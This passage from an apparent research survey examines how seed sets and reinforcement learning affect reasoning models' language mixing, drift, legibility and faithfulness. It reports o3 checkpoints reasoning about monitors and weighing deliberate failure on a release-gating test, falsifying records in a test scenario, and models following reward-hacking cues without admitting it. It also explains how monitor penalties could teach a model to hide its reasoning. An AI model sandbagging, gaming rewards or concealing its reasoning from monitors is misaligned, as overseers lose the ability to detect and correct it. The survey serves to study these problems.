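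| Llama-3.1-8B | Korean | 97.1% → 92.4% | 68.3% → 76.2% |

Llama switched from Ukrainian to English mostly between steps 100 and 250, while its accuracy rose sharply. Before training, it solved about 80% of the test problems in English, 26 points more than in Ukrainian, so it was more likely to earn the reward when it happened to try English on a Ukrainian problem. OLMo, whose original training was mostly in English, collapsed in every language the researchers tried. The larger 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed.

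Harder problems can also make a model mostly stop using the language it was taught, even if it kept using that language on easier ones. Qwen still wrote 94% of its words in Korean after 2,000 steps on the Korean school problems. When the researchers added harder problems, the share fell to 14.5%, and accuracy on the more difficult MATH-500 rose from 27.1% to 46.7%.

By contrast, a model trained by supervised fine-tuning on Korean solutions to the same mixture of problems wrote 96.8% of its words in Korean but solved only 30.9% of MATH-500. The researchers did not then train it by reinforcement learning, which would have directly tested a Korean seed set.

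Several ways to prevent Llama's collapse into English were tested on Ukrainian problems. A language consistency reward with a weight of 0.5 kept 81.6% of words in Ukrainian, but accuracy reached only 62.5%, compared with 70.9% without the reward. English's 26-point advantage was too small to outweigh that reward. Discarding rollouts that were mostly in English kept 88% of words in Ukrainian, with an accuracy of 63.8%.

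Limiting the sampling had a similar effect because, as in the two-style model, making the alternative rare protected the original language. When the model could choose only from the most probable tokens, those making up 80% of the total probability, it kept 81.9% of its words in Ukrainian and reached 64.2% accuracy.

If the reasoning collapses into English, a user who reads only Ukrainian can no longer follow it. An overseer who reads English may find it easier to follow, though Emmons and colleagues' legibility score would still fall to 0.

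In a larger study, *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) found that keeping the user's language can lower scores by less. They trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters, mostly on one language at a time, for 500 steps without a KL penalty, and rewarded reasoning either in English or in the language of the problem. When they rewarded the problem's language, 94.9% of rollouts stayed in it. Rewarding English instead raised average scores by only 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model, though the gap was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. Every run rewarded some language, so the study doesn't show what happens without such a reward.

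Dobler and colleagues rewarded reasoning in the problem's language only where at least 2.5% of the model's initial reasoning already used that language. Where a model uses the language less than that, a seed set could teach it to use the language more often.

### Seed sets in Japanese, Greek and other languages

Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, tested whether Japanese demonstrations and a reward for Japanese were enough to change a model's reasoning language. The experiment used Qwen-3-8B and Swallow, a version of Qwen-3-8B with extensive further training on Japanese text. Jinnai fine-tuned both models on solutions translated into Japanese, then gave them the same kind of reinforcement learning.

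Within a few hundred steps, Swallow was reasoning in Japanese 100% of the time. Qwen-3-8B used Japanese in only 6 of 192 responses at both 4,000 and 15,000 steps, always on tasks that explicitly asked for Japanese output. Jinnai concludes that both the earlier Japanese training and the language reward were necessary.

The experiment directly tests whether a seed set can establish a language, but Jinnai deliberately stopped the fine-tuning early so that reinforcement learning could shape the model's own style. Qwen-3-8B may never have come to use Japanese by default, in which case reinforcement learning had no such habit to undo. Longer fine-tuning might have produced a different result.

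Models that do adopt the language during fine-tuning have kept it through reinforcement learning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), four models fine-tuned to reason in Greek did so in 97.4% to 98.1% of measured cases, and a version with reinforcement learning did so in 98.3%. The two models in *ReasonXL* (2026) had reasoned only in English. Fine-tuning moved more than 70% of their reasoning into German, Italian, French or Spanish, and reinforcement learning completed the change.

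These results are the most encouraging for anyone who wants to use a seed set to determine the language of reasoning. The language persisted through reinforcement learning, but showing that the seed set alone was responsible would require a run whose reward ignored language.

In *ReasonXL*, fine-tuning lowered science scores by 4 to 11 points in one model and 25 to 34 in the other. After reinforcement learning, both models matched or exceeded their original overall scores in German and Italian and recovered most of the loss in French and Spanish. Accuracy measured right after fine-tuning can therefore exaggerate the lasting loss from teaching a model to reason in a new language.

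Fine-tuning can also make a model keep using one language when it is told to use another. One of the Greek models, instructed to reason in English, used another language on all 1,000 test items. Training on examples with reasoning in the same language as the question corrected this. Accuracy was 17.5 points lower with Greek reasoning than with English, a gap the researchers first attributed to the language but later traced to easier questions in the English group.

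### Does mixing languages help the model?

Mixing languages might help the model reason. A term may be more precise in one language, or the model may know a method better in the language it learned it in. If so, enforcing a single language should lower accuracy even after the model has had time to adapt, and well-chosen switches between languages should raise it. Alternatively, mixing might be a harmless habit that persists because the reward doesn't depend on it. Enforcing one language during training should then reduce accuracy little or not at all.

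Li and colleagues give the main evidence that mixing languages is useful. They studied QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team, which switched languages in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese problems but only 0.6% of its answers to English ones. Many switches were short, such as the English word "undefined" in a Chinese sentence about division by zero. In others, the model changed language completely when it got stuck, and often still failed to solve the problem.

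When the researchers blocked English words in answers to Chinese problems, accuracy fell by 5.6 points on MATH-500 but rose on 118 questions from Chinese college entrance examinations. They also trained a small classifier on the model's internal activity to predict which language switches would help. Using it to block or force switches raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on the examination questions, but the second gain varied widely between trials.

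Blocking words while a model writes is a harsh test, because the model learned to reason with those words available. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction itself may lower accuracy. DeepSeek's test is fairer in this respect, because its model could adapt to the language reward over thousands of steps. Its mathematics scores hardly changed, which supports the view that language mixing is mostly a habit. Its programming scores fell slightly, so some mixing may be useful.

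Much of the apparent benefit of mixing languages may come from access to a stronger language rather than from mixing itself. This would explain why enforcing Chinese helped on Chinese exam questions, and why enforcing Bengali or Swahili hurts performance more than enforcing French. It doesn't explain why the 1.5-billion-parameter model came to mix languages on problems that were already in English. At the start of that model's training, mixed responses earned an average reward of 0.44, compared with 0.28 for single-language responses. By step 1,200, mixed responses averaged 0.56 and single-language responses 0.61, but the share of mixed responses still rose to 100%. Mixing could have kept spreading after losing its early advantage, though the later comparison rests on very few single-language responses.

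The kind of language mixing also seems to matter. In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) analysed more than 80,000 chains of thought in several languages. Correct answers were more common when the switched words had the right meaning and when English dominated the reasoning. Wrong answers were more common when switching was frequent. These are correlations, and a model may switch more often because a problem is difficult.

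Lin and Jurgens also fine-tuned three models on small sets of about a million tokens per task and language. Translation exercises most consistently shifted the models' language mixing towards the patterns associated with correct answers, although they contained no examples of mixed-language reasoning. A seed set may therefore influence how a model mixes languages even if it never demonstrates such reasoning. They did not follow the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, so whether this influence lasts is unknown.

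## When does reinforcement learning make reasoning harder to read?

A chain of thought written entirely in English can still become hard to follow if words take on new meanings, grammar breaks down, or phrases appear that no reader understands. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) study this kind of drift with three theorems and an experiment on small models. They leave open whether switching between languages counts as drift, because bilingual people also switch.

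### A definition of drift

Sullivan and Koller define a model's language drift as the KL divergence between what people write and what the model writes, averaged over questions:

LD(π) = average over questions x of Σ P(y | x) log[P(y | x)/π(y | x)]

Here y is a chain of thought with its answer, P is the probability that a person would write it, and π is the probability that the model would. Nobody can calculate P, so the proofs treat it as unknown but fixed. A KL penalty uses the same kind of measure, but with the trained model's distribution first. Drift puts the human distribution first, so it rises when the model stops writing things that people would write. A model can therefore have high drift even if everything it writes is clear.

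Suppose that 90% of people's solutions to the pen problem reach 69, and the other 10% contain a slip and reach 71. All of them are in plain English. Four models might then score as follows:

| Model | Clear and correct | Clear but mistaken | Gibberish | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes as people do | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0 |
| More accurate | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0.14 |
| Almost perfect | 99.99% | 0.01% | 0% | 0.60 |
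| Half gibberish | 45% | 5% | 50% | 0.69 |

The almost perfect model has nearly as much drift as the one that writes gibberish half the time, because it has almost stopped making a mistake that people make. The theorems are about this kind of drift, which is only loosely related to legibility.

### What the theorems prove

Sullivan and Koller prove that, in reinforcement learning, a reward for correct answers puts no upper limit on drift. They treat a training run as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls. They imagine a model that always gives the right answer, but only after the chain of thought that people would be least likely to write. As this model's share of a mixture with the starting model rises from one half to two thirds, three quarters and so on, the expected reward never falls, but ordinary reasoning becomes rarer and drift grows without limit.

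The proof works for any starting model, including one fine-tuned on flawless demonstrations. No seed set can therefore rule out drift in principle.

However, the proof lets a run jump from the starting model to an unreadable one in a single update. Real training can reinforce only the text it samples, and a well-seeded model would almost never write the least human-like chain. The proof also assumes that a correct answer can follow any text. But on hard problems the model may need its chain of thought as working memory, and unreadable text that serves this purpose may be difficult to find. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* reports that a small model rewarded for unreadable but useful reasoning failed to find any. Sullivan and Koller themselves say that reinforcement learning makes drift possible but does not in itself cause it.

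The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal result is the starting model π₀ reweighted by reward, as in the two-style model, which gives:

log[π₀(y)/π(y)] = log Z − R(y)/β

Here Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, log Z is at most 1/β, so the trained model's drift can exceed the starting model's by at most 1/β. A penalty therefore restores only a very loose limit on drift. At β = 0.001, it allows 1,000 units of extra drift, while the model that wrote gibberish half the time had only 0.69.

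Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, has a finite limit on drift. Sullivan and Koller treat it as a sequence of models whose loss on the demonstrations never rises. Drift then depends on how far human writing is from the demonstrations, which is fixed once the developer chooses them, and on how far the demonstrations are from the model's writing, which the loss limits. The limit on drift can still be very large, particularly if the demonstrations almost never contain things that people often write. It also depends on the fine-tuning loss, which no longer applies once reinforcement learning begins.

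The remaining theorem is that any cap on drift also caps the reward. A perfect model never gives a wrong answer, but people sometimes do, so a perfect model has infinite drift. Mixing a little of the perfect model into the best model allowed under some cap raises the reward. The mixture must therefore exceed the cap, because otherwise the original would not have been the best model allowed.

This proof doesn't show how much a cap would reduce reward. Sullivan and Koller concede that the extra drift can come entirely from the answers, with the chains of thought unchanged. In the pen example, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.99% more than quadruples the drift without changing a word of the correct solution.

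They reply that this can still be a real change in language. On a problem that people usually get wrong, most human reasoning leads to a wrong answer, so if a model writes the same reasoning but then gives the right answer, its words must have changed meaning. This is a fair point about a model that keeps the human reasoning. But a model could also write a correct argument that people seldom think of yet can easily follow, as readers of a new mathematical proof often do. Its drift would then rise even though its reasoning remained legible.

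Sullivan and Koller suggest that the theorem may explain why rewards for consistent language can lower accuracy. They have not yet tested this experimentally, but they plan to.

### Thirty small training runs

Drift does not always occur, and Sullivan and Koller hypothesise that it depends on the task. Some tasks only require a model to use its existing skills more reliably, which they call behaviour sharpening. On these tasks, reinforcement learning should keep the model close to its starting point, consistent with the findings of Shenfeld and colleagues. Other tasks require the model to discover new ways of solving problems. Because the reward does nothing to preserve the wording, new ways of writing may arise as a side effect.

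To test this, they trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained each model five times with reinforcement learning and five times with supervised fine-tuning, for 30 runs in total. Because the models were small and weak, easy problems could stand in for hard ones, and these problems had written solutions to use for fine-tuning.

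The researchers measured legibility by cutting each chain of thought at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and asking three small chat models to guess the answer from each fragment without seeing the question. The reasoning counted as legible if the chat models guessed the answer that the trained model went on to give, whether or not that answer was correct. A second test replaced the chat models with sibling models, which had the same base and the same type of training as the trained model but a different random seed.

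| Measure | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training (first answer / last answer) | 6% / 2% | 2% / 1% | 41% / 20% |
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility gap, outside readers | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| The same gap at similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Legibility gap, sibling readers | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
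| The same gap at similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

A negative gap means readers followed the reasoning better after fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning. Each figure sums up the gap across all ten cuts.

There are two figures for accuracy before training because base models keep generating new questions after they answer the original one. Sullivan and Koller therefore counted correct first answers separately from correct last answers. The reward checked only the last answer. Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems, and roughly two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after the first answer. Llama and Gemma could solve far fewer problems before training. Their reasoning became less legible and Qwen's did not, as the hypothesis predicts.

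Three models are a small sample for such a conclusion, and Qwen differs from the others in more than its initial skill. The measure is also imperfect, since a reader may fail to guess the answer because the wording is strange or only because the main calculation comes late in the text. Fine-tuning on human solutions may also have made the resulting models' reasoning unusually easy for the readers to predict. The gap is between two kinds of training, so it doesn't show how much legibility any model lost during training.

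The samples suggest the drift was mild. In one problem, a groomer charges $100 to groom a dog and gives a 30% discount. The Llama model trained by reinforcement learning called the $100 "the cost of the dog", then correctly gave $70 as the cost of grooming. In another, it wrote "2 − 25 = 23" instead of "25 − 2 = 23". Gemma stated the number of chicken sausages twice in a row. A person can follow all of this with little trouble, but a phrase used with a changed meaning could mislead a monitor in a less obvious case.

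The drifted text still affected the answers. When Sullivan and Koller replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning of similar length from another problem, the model became much less likely to give its original answer.

They conclude from the sibling test that separate runs drifted in different directions. The Llama models did not read one another's reasoning well, as they might have if they had all developed the same shorthand. A developer therefore can't assume that a sibling model will be a good monitor. However, the scores don't fully establish that the runs drifted in different directions, because the reasoning could simply have been harder for any reader. Outside readers had even more trouble with it than the siblings did, relative to how well each group read the fine-tuned models' reasoning.

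None of the 30 runs applied reinforcement learning after a seed set. Each began from a base model and used one type of training, so the experiment did not test whether the effects of demonstrations persist through reinforcement learning. The closest thing to a seed set was the two worked examples in plain English included in every prompt. Llama and Gemma drifted despite these examples, but unlike fine-tuning, examples in a prompt do not change a model's parameters.

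*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that when reinforcement learning followed supervised learning, the reasoning became more important to the model's answers and more useful to an outside checker trying to reach the same answer. This is encouraging, but such reasoning could still contain odd wording.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also reports that monitorability improved early in reinforcement learning, though the size of the improvement depended strongly on the data. Varied data and examples of following instructions mattered most. Very hard tasks brought almost no improvement, and longer responses could reduce it even while accuracy rose. This fits with Sullivan and Koller's view that readability is most at risk on difficult tasks, although the two papers measure different properties.

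### Was DeepSeek-R1's reasoning illegible?

The worst examples of unreadable reasoning come from large released models. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, compared 14 models and reported that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote random words, nonsensical phrases and foreign characters before giving coherent final answers. Anthropic's Claude models were noticeably more legible. Larger models tended to be less legible than smaller ones trained in the same way, and legibility fell on harder questions.

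Jose tested R1 on 100 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, with the multiple-choice options removed. He sampled three responses to each question and had GPT-4o grade the reasoning, with higher scores for text that was harder to read. R1 averaged 4.30, while R1-Zero, which was trained without cold-start demonstrations, averaged 4.59. If these scores are right, DeepSeek's edited demonstrations, filtered examples and language rewards together made little difference to legibility on hard questions.

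But the result for R1 did not hold up. R1's parameters are public, so various companies run the model on their own servers, and a badly configured server can make it produce something close to random words. The blogger nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, repeated the experiment with Jose's code and a different hosting company:

| Measure | Original host | New host |
|---|---|---|
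| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Responses scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Responses scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

nostalgebraist recalculated the figures for the original host from Jose's data. Jose's paper gives a higher share of responses scoring 7 or more (29.4%), but the difference between the hosts is large with either figure.

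The accuracy of the answers suggests that the original host was at fault. On the questions where its reasoning had been least legible, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of the new host's. A faulty server could make R1 both less coherent and less accurate, but it is unlikely to make R1 better at science. Both hosts appear to have stored the model's parameters at the same reduced precision, so precision probably doesn't explain the difference.

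In the comments on *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, Jose agreed that faulty hosting had contaminated his results and that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He also reported feedback that GPT-4o had given some reasoning too high an illegibility score because it was hard to follow, though still legible. Another reader had also tried and failed to reproduce the R1 result.

Cutting off the reasoning once it became illegible lowered accuracy by 53%. Jose took this as a sign that models make some use of illegible passages, and still considers the idea worth attention. But the cut also removes whatever comes later, so the loss doesn't show that the strange words themselves helped.

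Jose and nostalgebraist agree that illegible text could help a model somewhat, but less than the legible reasoning it could have written instead. Jose also tested 100 responses to each of 100 questions and found little overall relationship between legibility and accuracy.

R1's reasoning therefore seems to be mostly readable when the model runs properly. The seed set may have had a lasting effect, but R1's later training also favoured readable text. R1-Zero would be a natural comparison, but the same hosting problem may have affected its score, and nostalgebraist's repeat covered only R1. The figures of 4.30 and 4.59 no longer reliably show how much DeepSeek's changes improved legibility.

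### How o3's vocabulary changed

The evidence for drift is stronger for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, because OpenAI researchers could follow the same model through training instead of comparing it with other models. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined checkpoints (saved copies) of o3 from a period of reinforcement learning before any safety training. They were studying "metagaming", their term for reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor a task.

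Researchers found that the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare in early checkpoints of o3. As training went on, o3 used them more often, and increasingly to refer to something outside the task that might be checking or grading its work. Because all three are ordinary English words, the researchers needed extensive manual review to notice the change, and a legibility score might miss it completely.

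Another example is "Redwood". Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, but o3 seemed to use the name for nearly anything related to safety or evaluation. In the tests the researchers examined, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

The late checkpoint also wrote much stranger phrases. While reasoning about whether anyone would notice that it had broken a rule, o3 wrote "They can inspect vantage of conversation". In a longer passage, which appears in the forum discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, the model reasons about whether the developers could tell deliberate failure from incompetence on a test where a high score would prevent its release. In the middle of a fairly clear argument, it writes "But overshadow parted illusions".

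A reader can follow much of this text without learning why the model acted as it did. In the same discussion, one of the researchers said the reasoning was so long, indirect and dependent on private vocabulary that it was often consistent with several incompatible explanations of the same action.

These checkpoints give direct evidence that a model's language can change during reinforcement learning. The researchers couldn't use them to test the influence of a seed set, because they had no second version of o3 with different demonstrations. They also don't describe the examples that o3 started from.

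### Did late fine-tuning make o3 worse?

The most notorious samples of o3's reasoning contain long runs of repeated words, such as "disclaim disclaim illusions". Schoen at first attributed the repetition to reinforcement learning on capabilities, but changed that view after seeing that reasoning from the earlier checkpoints contained odd words and altered meanings without the same extreme repetition.

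OpenAI's safety training came later and included deliberative alignment, which is supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning about the company's safety rules. Schoen now thinks this fine-tuning likely caused much of the repetition. If so, fine-tuning on reasoning text can make a model's reasoning harder to read, even though developers use seed sets partly to make it easier to read. This would not contradict Sullivan and Koller, because their limit on drift under fine-tuning is finite but may be very high.

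The timing alone does not prove the cause, because OpenAI may have changed other things between the two versions. The fine-tuning also came after long reinforcement learning, while a seed set comes before it, and a model that already has unusual habits may react differently to new examples.

Safety training also changed how much o3 wrote about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya tested the model on a task that tempted it to falsify records at a water treatment plant. Between the late checkpoint and the released version, the share of responses with metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the share with misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about being monitored. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

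### Is drift the default?

In forum discussions in 2026, researchers disagreed about what o3 implies for other models. Schoen argued that developers should expect rewards for correct answers to shift the meanings of words, unless they take steps to prevent it. Schoen agreed that the released o3 was an extreme case because of its repetition, but expected changes of meaning in other models too. On this view, readable reasoning in other companies' models is weak counterevidence, because those companies may have trained the reasoning text directly without saying so.

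The o3 checkpoints are the best evidence for this position. R1-Zero offers some support, because its reasoning was hard to read before DeepSeek added countermeasures. Strange language persisted in at least one later OpenAI model. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a sample of GPT-5's reasoning, published by the evaluation organisation METR, that includes the fragment "Ear illusions". Jose withdrew his own evidence on R1 but said that Schoen's claims held up well without it.

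Schoen predicted reasoning that would resemble the hurried notes people write for themselves, which nobody else can read, rather than a wholly new language. Such reasoning would be a problem for monitoring even if the model had no tendency to hide anything.

Others, including nostalgebraist, doubted that this kind of drift is the normal result. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist describes R1's reasoning on hard science questions as long but fluent throughout, whereas o3's soon becomes unintelligible. In the forum discussions, nostalgebraist said that models from many other developers also reason fluently, including some that are more capable than o3 or were probably trained with more reinforcement learning. If solving hard problems forced models into private language, some of these models should have become as strange as o3. On this view, legibility depends on the starting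 model and the details of training, so the seed set could matter.

This argument is strongest against the claim that greater capability requires unreadable reasoning. It is weaker against Schoen's narrower claim about changes in meaning, because a casual reader might not notice that a word like "scoreboard" had taken on a special sense. Much of nostalgebraist's evidence also comes from reading samples rather than systematic measurement.

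Some strange-looking reasoning may simply imitate human notes. One participant studied DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training penalised length, on puzzles about the order of events named after animals. Late in its reasoning, the model dropped verbs and spaces and shortened the animals' names. This saved no tokens in one passage, which took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 when the participant wrote the words out in full. "Dg", for example, takes two tokens, while "Dog" takes one. The model had probably picked up the look of human shorthand without its benefits. Such reasoning is harder to read, but it still resembles what people write.

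The two sides also disagreed about what could count as evidence. According to nostalgebraist, no released model could count against Schoen's view if illegible reasoning supports it and legible reasoning only suggests hidden countermeasures. Schoen replied that knowing which countermeasures a company used matters a great deal, and that researchers shouldn't draw conclusions from models whose training they know little about. Both have a point, since released models can't settle whether drift is the default as long as their developers don't disclose how they trained the reasoning.

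### Why comparing models can't isolate the seed set

It is difficult to identify what makes reasoning readable in the Claude models. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic said that it had once rewarded Claude's reasoning directly but stopped before Claude 4.5, while still fine-tuning new models on reasoning from earlier ones. If Claude's reasoning stayed clear without the direct reward, that fine-tuning might be responsible. This is perhaps the most promising evidence from a released model that reasoning that starts out readable can stay readable.

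But some direct training of the chain of thought may have continued by accident. Redwood Research, in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, describes an error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward in several later Claude models. OpenAI has had a similar problem in some training runs, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that similar leaks had affected all of Anthropic's models. If he is right, there is no clean test of the effect of the demonstrations alone.

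Claude's writing is easier to read than other models', but it has also drifted into quirks of its own. Sullivan and Koller give an example from a tool that translates "Claudish" into plain English. The tool turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge".

Developers of models with public parameters also leave out important details. *Open-weight training practices and implications for CoT monitorability* reviews several of their training recipes and finds that many omit how strongly the developer trained the reasoning text. Some developers do describe this training. DeepSeek used a reward model for harmlessness that scored R1's reasoning as well as its answers. MiniMax trained M1's reasoning heavily against a reward model, which kept favouring longer text until the company corrected it. The Qwen team did not specify whether its later preference training covered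 the reasoning or only the answers.

Suppose a researcher finds that R1's reasoning is clearer than o3's. The two models differ in their original training text, their demonstrations, the length and difficulty of their reinforcement learning, the rewards that affected their reasoning, and their later fine-tuning. Adding more models doesn't help much to isolate the cause if these differences tend to occur together. For example, a company that carefully edits its demonstrations is also more likely to filter its later data and reward readable reasoning.

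Models from the same company may not be independent cases. Some participants in the forum discussions thought it plausible that OpenAI had used reasoning written by o3 as cold-start demonstrations for its GPT-5 models, though they had no confirmation. If so, GPT-5's strange vocabulary could have come partly from those demonstrations, and its reasoning could have been hard to read before its own reinforcement learning began.

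## Does a readable seed set make the reasoning more faithful?

A readable seed set can help make a model's reasoning more faithful if its examples openly state what led to each answer, but readability alone is not enough. In one experiment, the benefit of such examples grew during reinforcement learning. In another, mismatches between reasoning and answers became more common after a cold start. Recent models can solve fairly hard problems without writing any reasoning, which limits how much any seed set can improve faithfulness.

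In the unfaithful solution to the pen problem, the model invented two returned pens to justify a teacher's answer of 71. A filter for correct answers would remove that solution, but only because the teacher was wrong. If the teacher had given the correct answer, 69, a model could have copied it and written a tidy calculation afterwards, and the solution would have passed filters for both correctness and readability.

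### How seed data could teach unfaithful reasoning

Rewriting demonstrations for readability and filtering out bad ones could each make the reasoning less faithful, though both risks are still hypotheses.

Rewriting a model's reasoning for use as training data, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero's, could weaken the link between what the trained model writes and what it computes. Suppose R1-Zero had written the last step of the pen problem as "84 − 10 = 74, 74 − 5 = 69", and an editor shortened this to "84 − 15 = 69". A model fine-tuned on the short version learns to do the middle step without writing it.

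However, fine-tuning also trains the model to predict the answer from the rewritten chain, so a rewrite that keeps every step could support the answer as well as the original did. A good test would be to fine-tune one model on the raw chains and another on the rewritten ones, train both with the same reinforcement learning, and compare how much their answers depend on their reasoning.

Filtering could favour examples in which the model behaves badly but its reasoning doesn't show it. Suppose a developer samples 1,000 solutions to problems whose files happen to include an answer key. In 200 of them, the model copies the correct answer from the key. The reasoning discloses the copying in 50 of these and presents a convincing solution in the other 150. A filter for clean reasoning might remove 40 of the 50 disclosures, because "the key gives 69" is not a solution, and keep all 150 convincing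 solutions. The share of copied answers that are disclosed would fall from 25% to about 6%.

The developer could avoid this by removing all 200, but would need a way to detect copying that doesn't rely on the reasoning text. One way is to delete the key and see whether the model still reaches the same answer.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that even when developers reward individual reasoning steps, models can learn to write steps that the reward model rates as sound but that have no connection to the final answer. Filtering the seed set also selects for how the reasoning looks, though its effect may be weaker because it happens only once.

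### Teaching a model to admit its shortcuts

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, ran the most direct test of whether reasoning stays honest during reinforcement learning. They first fine-tuned a model to acknowledge the cues in the prompt that influenced it, a stage they call verbalization fine-tuning. Each cue pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.

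On the pen problem, such a demonstration might read: "I get 69, but the prompt says a professor thinks the answer is 71. I'll go with the professor, so 71." The answer is wrong, and most filters developers describe would remove the example. It is still useful for this purpose because the reader can see where the 71 came from.

The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning in a setting where the cue showed which wrong answer would earn a high reward, so the model earned more reward by following the cue than by solving the problem. They compared it with a model that had no preparation and one that had gone through a debiasing stage meant to make it resist cues.

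| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Admitted the cue's influence, after reinforcement learning | Followed the cue without admitting it, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 94% | 6% |
| None | 11% | 88% |
| Debiasing | 1% | 99% |

The original model acknowledged the cues' influence 8% of the time. Verbalization fine-tuning raised this to 43%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 94%. The researchers changed only the preparation, so this is direct evidence that a habit taught by demonstrations can persist, and even grow, under later training.

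Verbalization fine-tuning made the model's exploitation of the cues visible in its reasoning, where a monitor could catch it, but did not stop the exploitation. In each row the two figures add up to about 100%, which implies that all three models were following the cue almost every time by the end.

Admissions became more common during reinforcement learning even though the reward was for the answer, not the admission. One possible explanation is that a chain of thought that mentions the cue is more likely to follow it. Suppose that of 100 rollouts, 30 follow the cue and contain an admission, 40 follow it without one, and 30 don't follow it. Admissions then make up 43% of the rollouts that follow the cue, the same share as after the fine-tuning. All 30 rollouts with an admission receive the reward, but only 57% of the others do. Under GRPO, the rollouts with an admission would have an average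 advantage of 0.65, and the rest would average −0.28. Training would therefore make admissions more common.

If this explanation is right, the result depends on the reward not penalising the model for admitting that it followed a cue. If a monitor read the reasoning and took away the reward whenever the model admitted this, only rollouts that didn't mention the cue would be rewarded for following it, and training would favour hiding the cue's influence.

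The debiasing result is also relevant to the filtering hypothesis. A model trained to resist cues sees examples of good behaviour but none of admitting to bad behaviour. When reinforcement learning later rewarded the bad behaviour, this model learned it anyway and admitted the influence only 1% of the time, compared with 11% for the unprepared model. A seed set with only well-behaved examples might have a similar effect, though debiasing is not the same as filtering out admissions.

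Reinforcement learning used different cues from fine-tuning, so the model had learned more than a few fixed phrases. But the new cues were still hints in a prompt that pointed to a wrong answer. These figures don't show whether the model would also admit to something quite different, such as secretly editing its own tests as a coding agent. It is also hard to tell how selective the admissions were after reinforcement learning. When almost every answer follows the cue, a model that mentioned every cue, whether or not it mattered, would score just as well.

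### Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

Admitting a cue is only one part of faithfulness. Another is whether the model uses its written reasoning to reach the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* measures this by cutting the chain of thought short at each token and checking how likely the model is to give the answer it eventually gave. With T tokens in the chain, the measure is:

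CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

CIR stands for causal importance of reasoning. Here pₖ and p_T are the probabilities of the final answer after the first k tokens of the chain and after the whole chain. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of answering 69 throughout the first half of its chain and a 90% chance throughout the second half. With natural logarithms, each token in the first half contributes about 0.37 and each token in the second half contributes 0, so the CIR is about 0.18. If the chance is already 90% at the start and stays there, the CIR is 0, even if the chain is correct and easy to read.

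A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether an outside model can recover an answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers deleted the answer wherever it appeared in the chain, then had GPT-4o-mini work out the answer twice, once with the question and once without it. The chain passes if both attempts agree. The test is lenient because a chain can pass without containing every step.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that already followed instructions, on 40 puzzle and calculation tasks. Without a seed set, reinforcement learning reduced the causal importance of the reasoning (CIR) on 19 tasks and its sufficiency on 17. By the end of training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1. Only the tasks on which accuracy rose by more than 50 points showed reliable gains on both measures.

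This is probably because the model didn't need to reason in writing on many of these tasks. The researchers also trained a version to answer without a chain of thought, and it was about as accurate or better on the tasks where the written reasoning had ended up with low scores. On a task about manipulating grids of numbers, for example, the reasoning model's chain of thought shrank to a vague plan while its accuracy rose. On geometry problems, it wrote out slopes and equations of lines, which an outside checker could follow to the answer.

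When the researchers began by fine-tuning the model on a small set of high-quality reasoning examples, both measures rose substantially and kept improving during reinforcement learning. This second direct test of persistence supports using a seed set. The examples showed good reasoning, rather than the admissions of bad behaviour used in verbalization fine-tuning.

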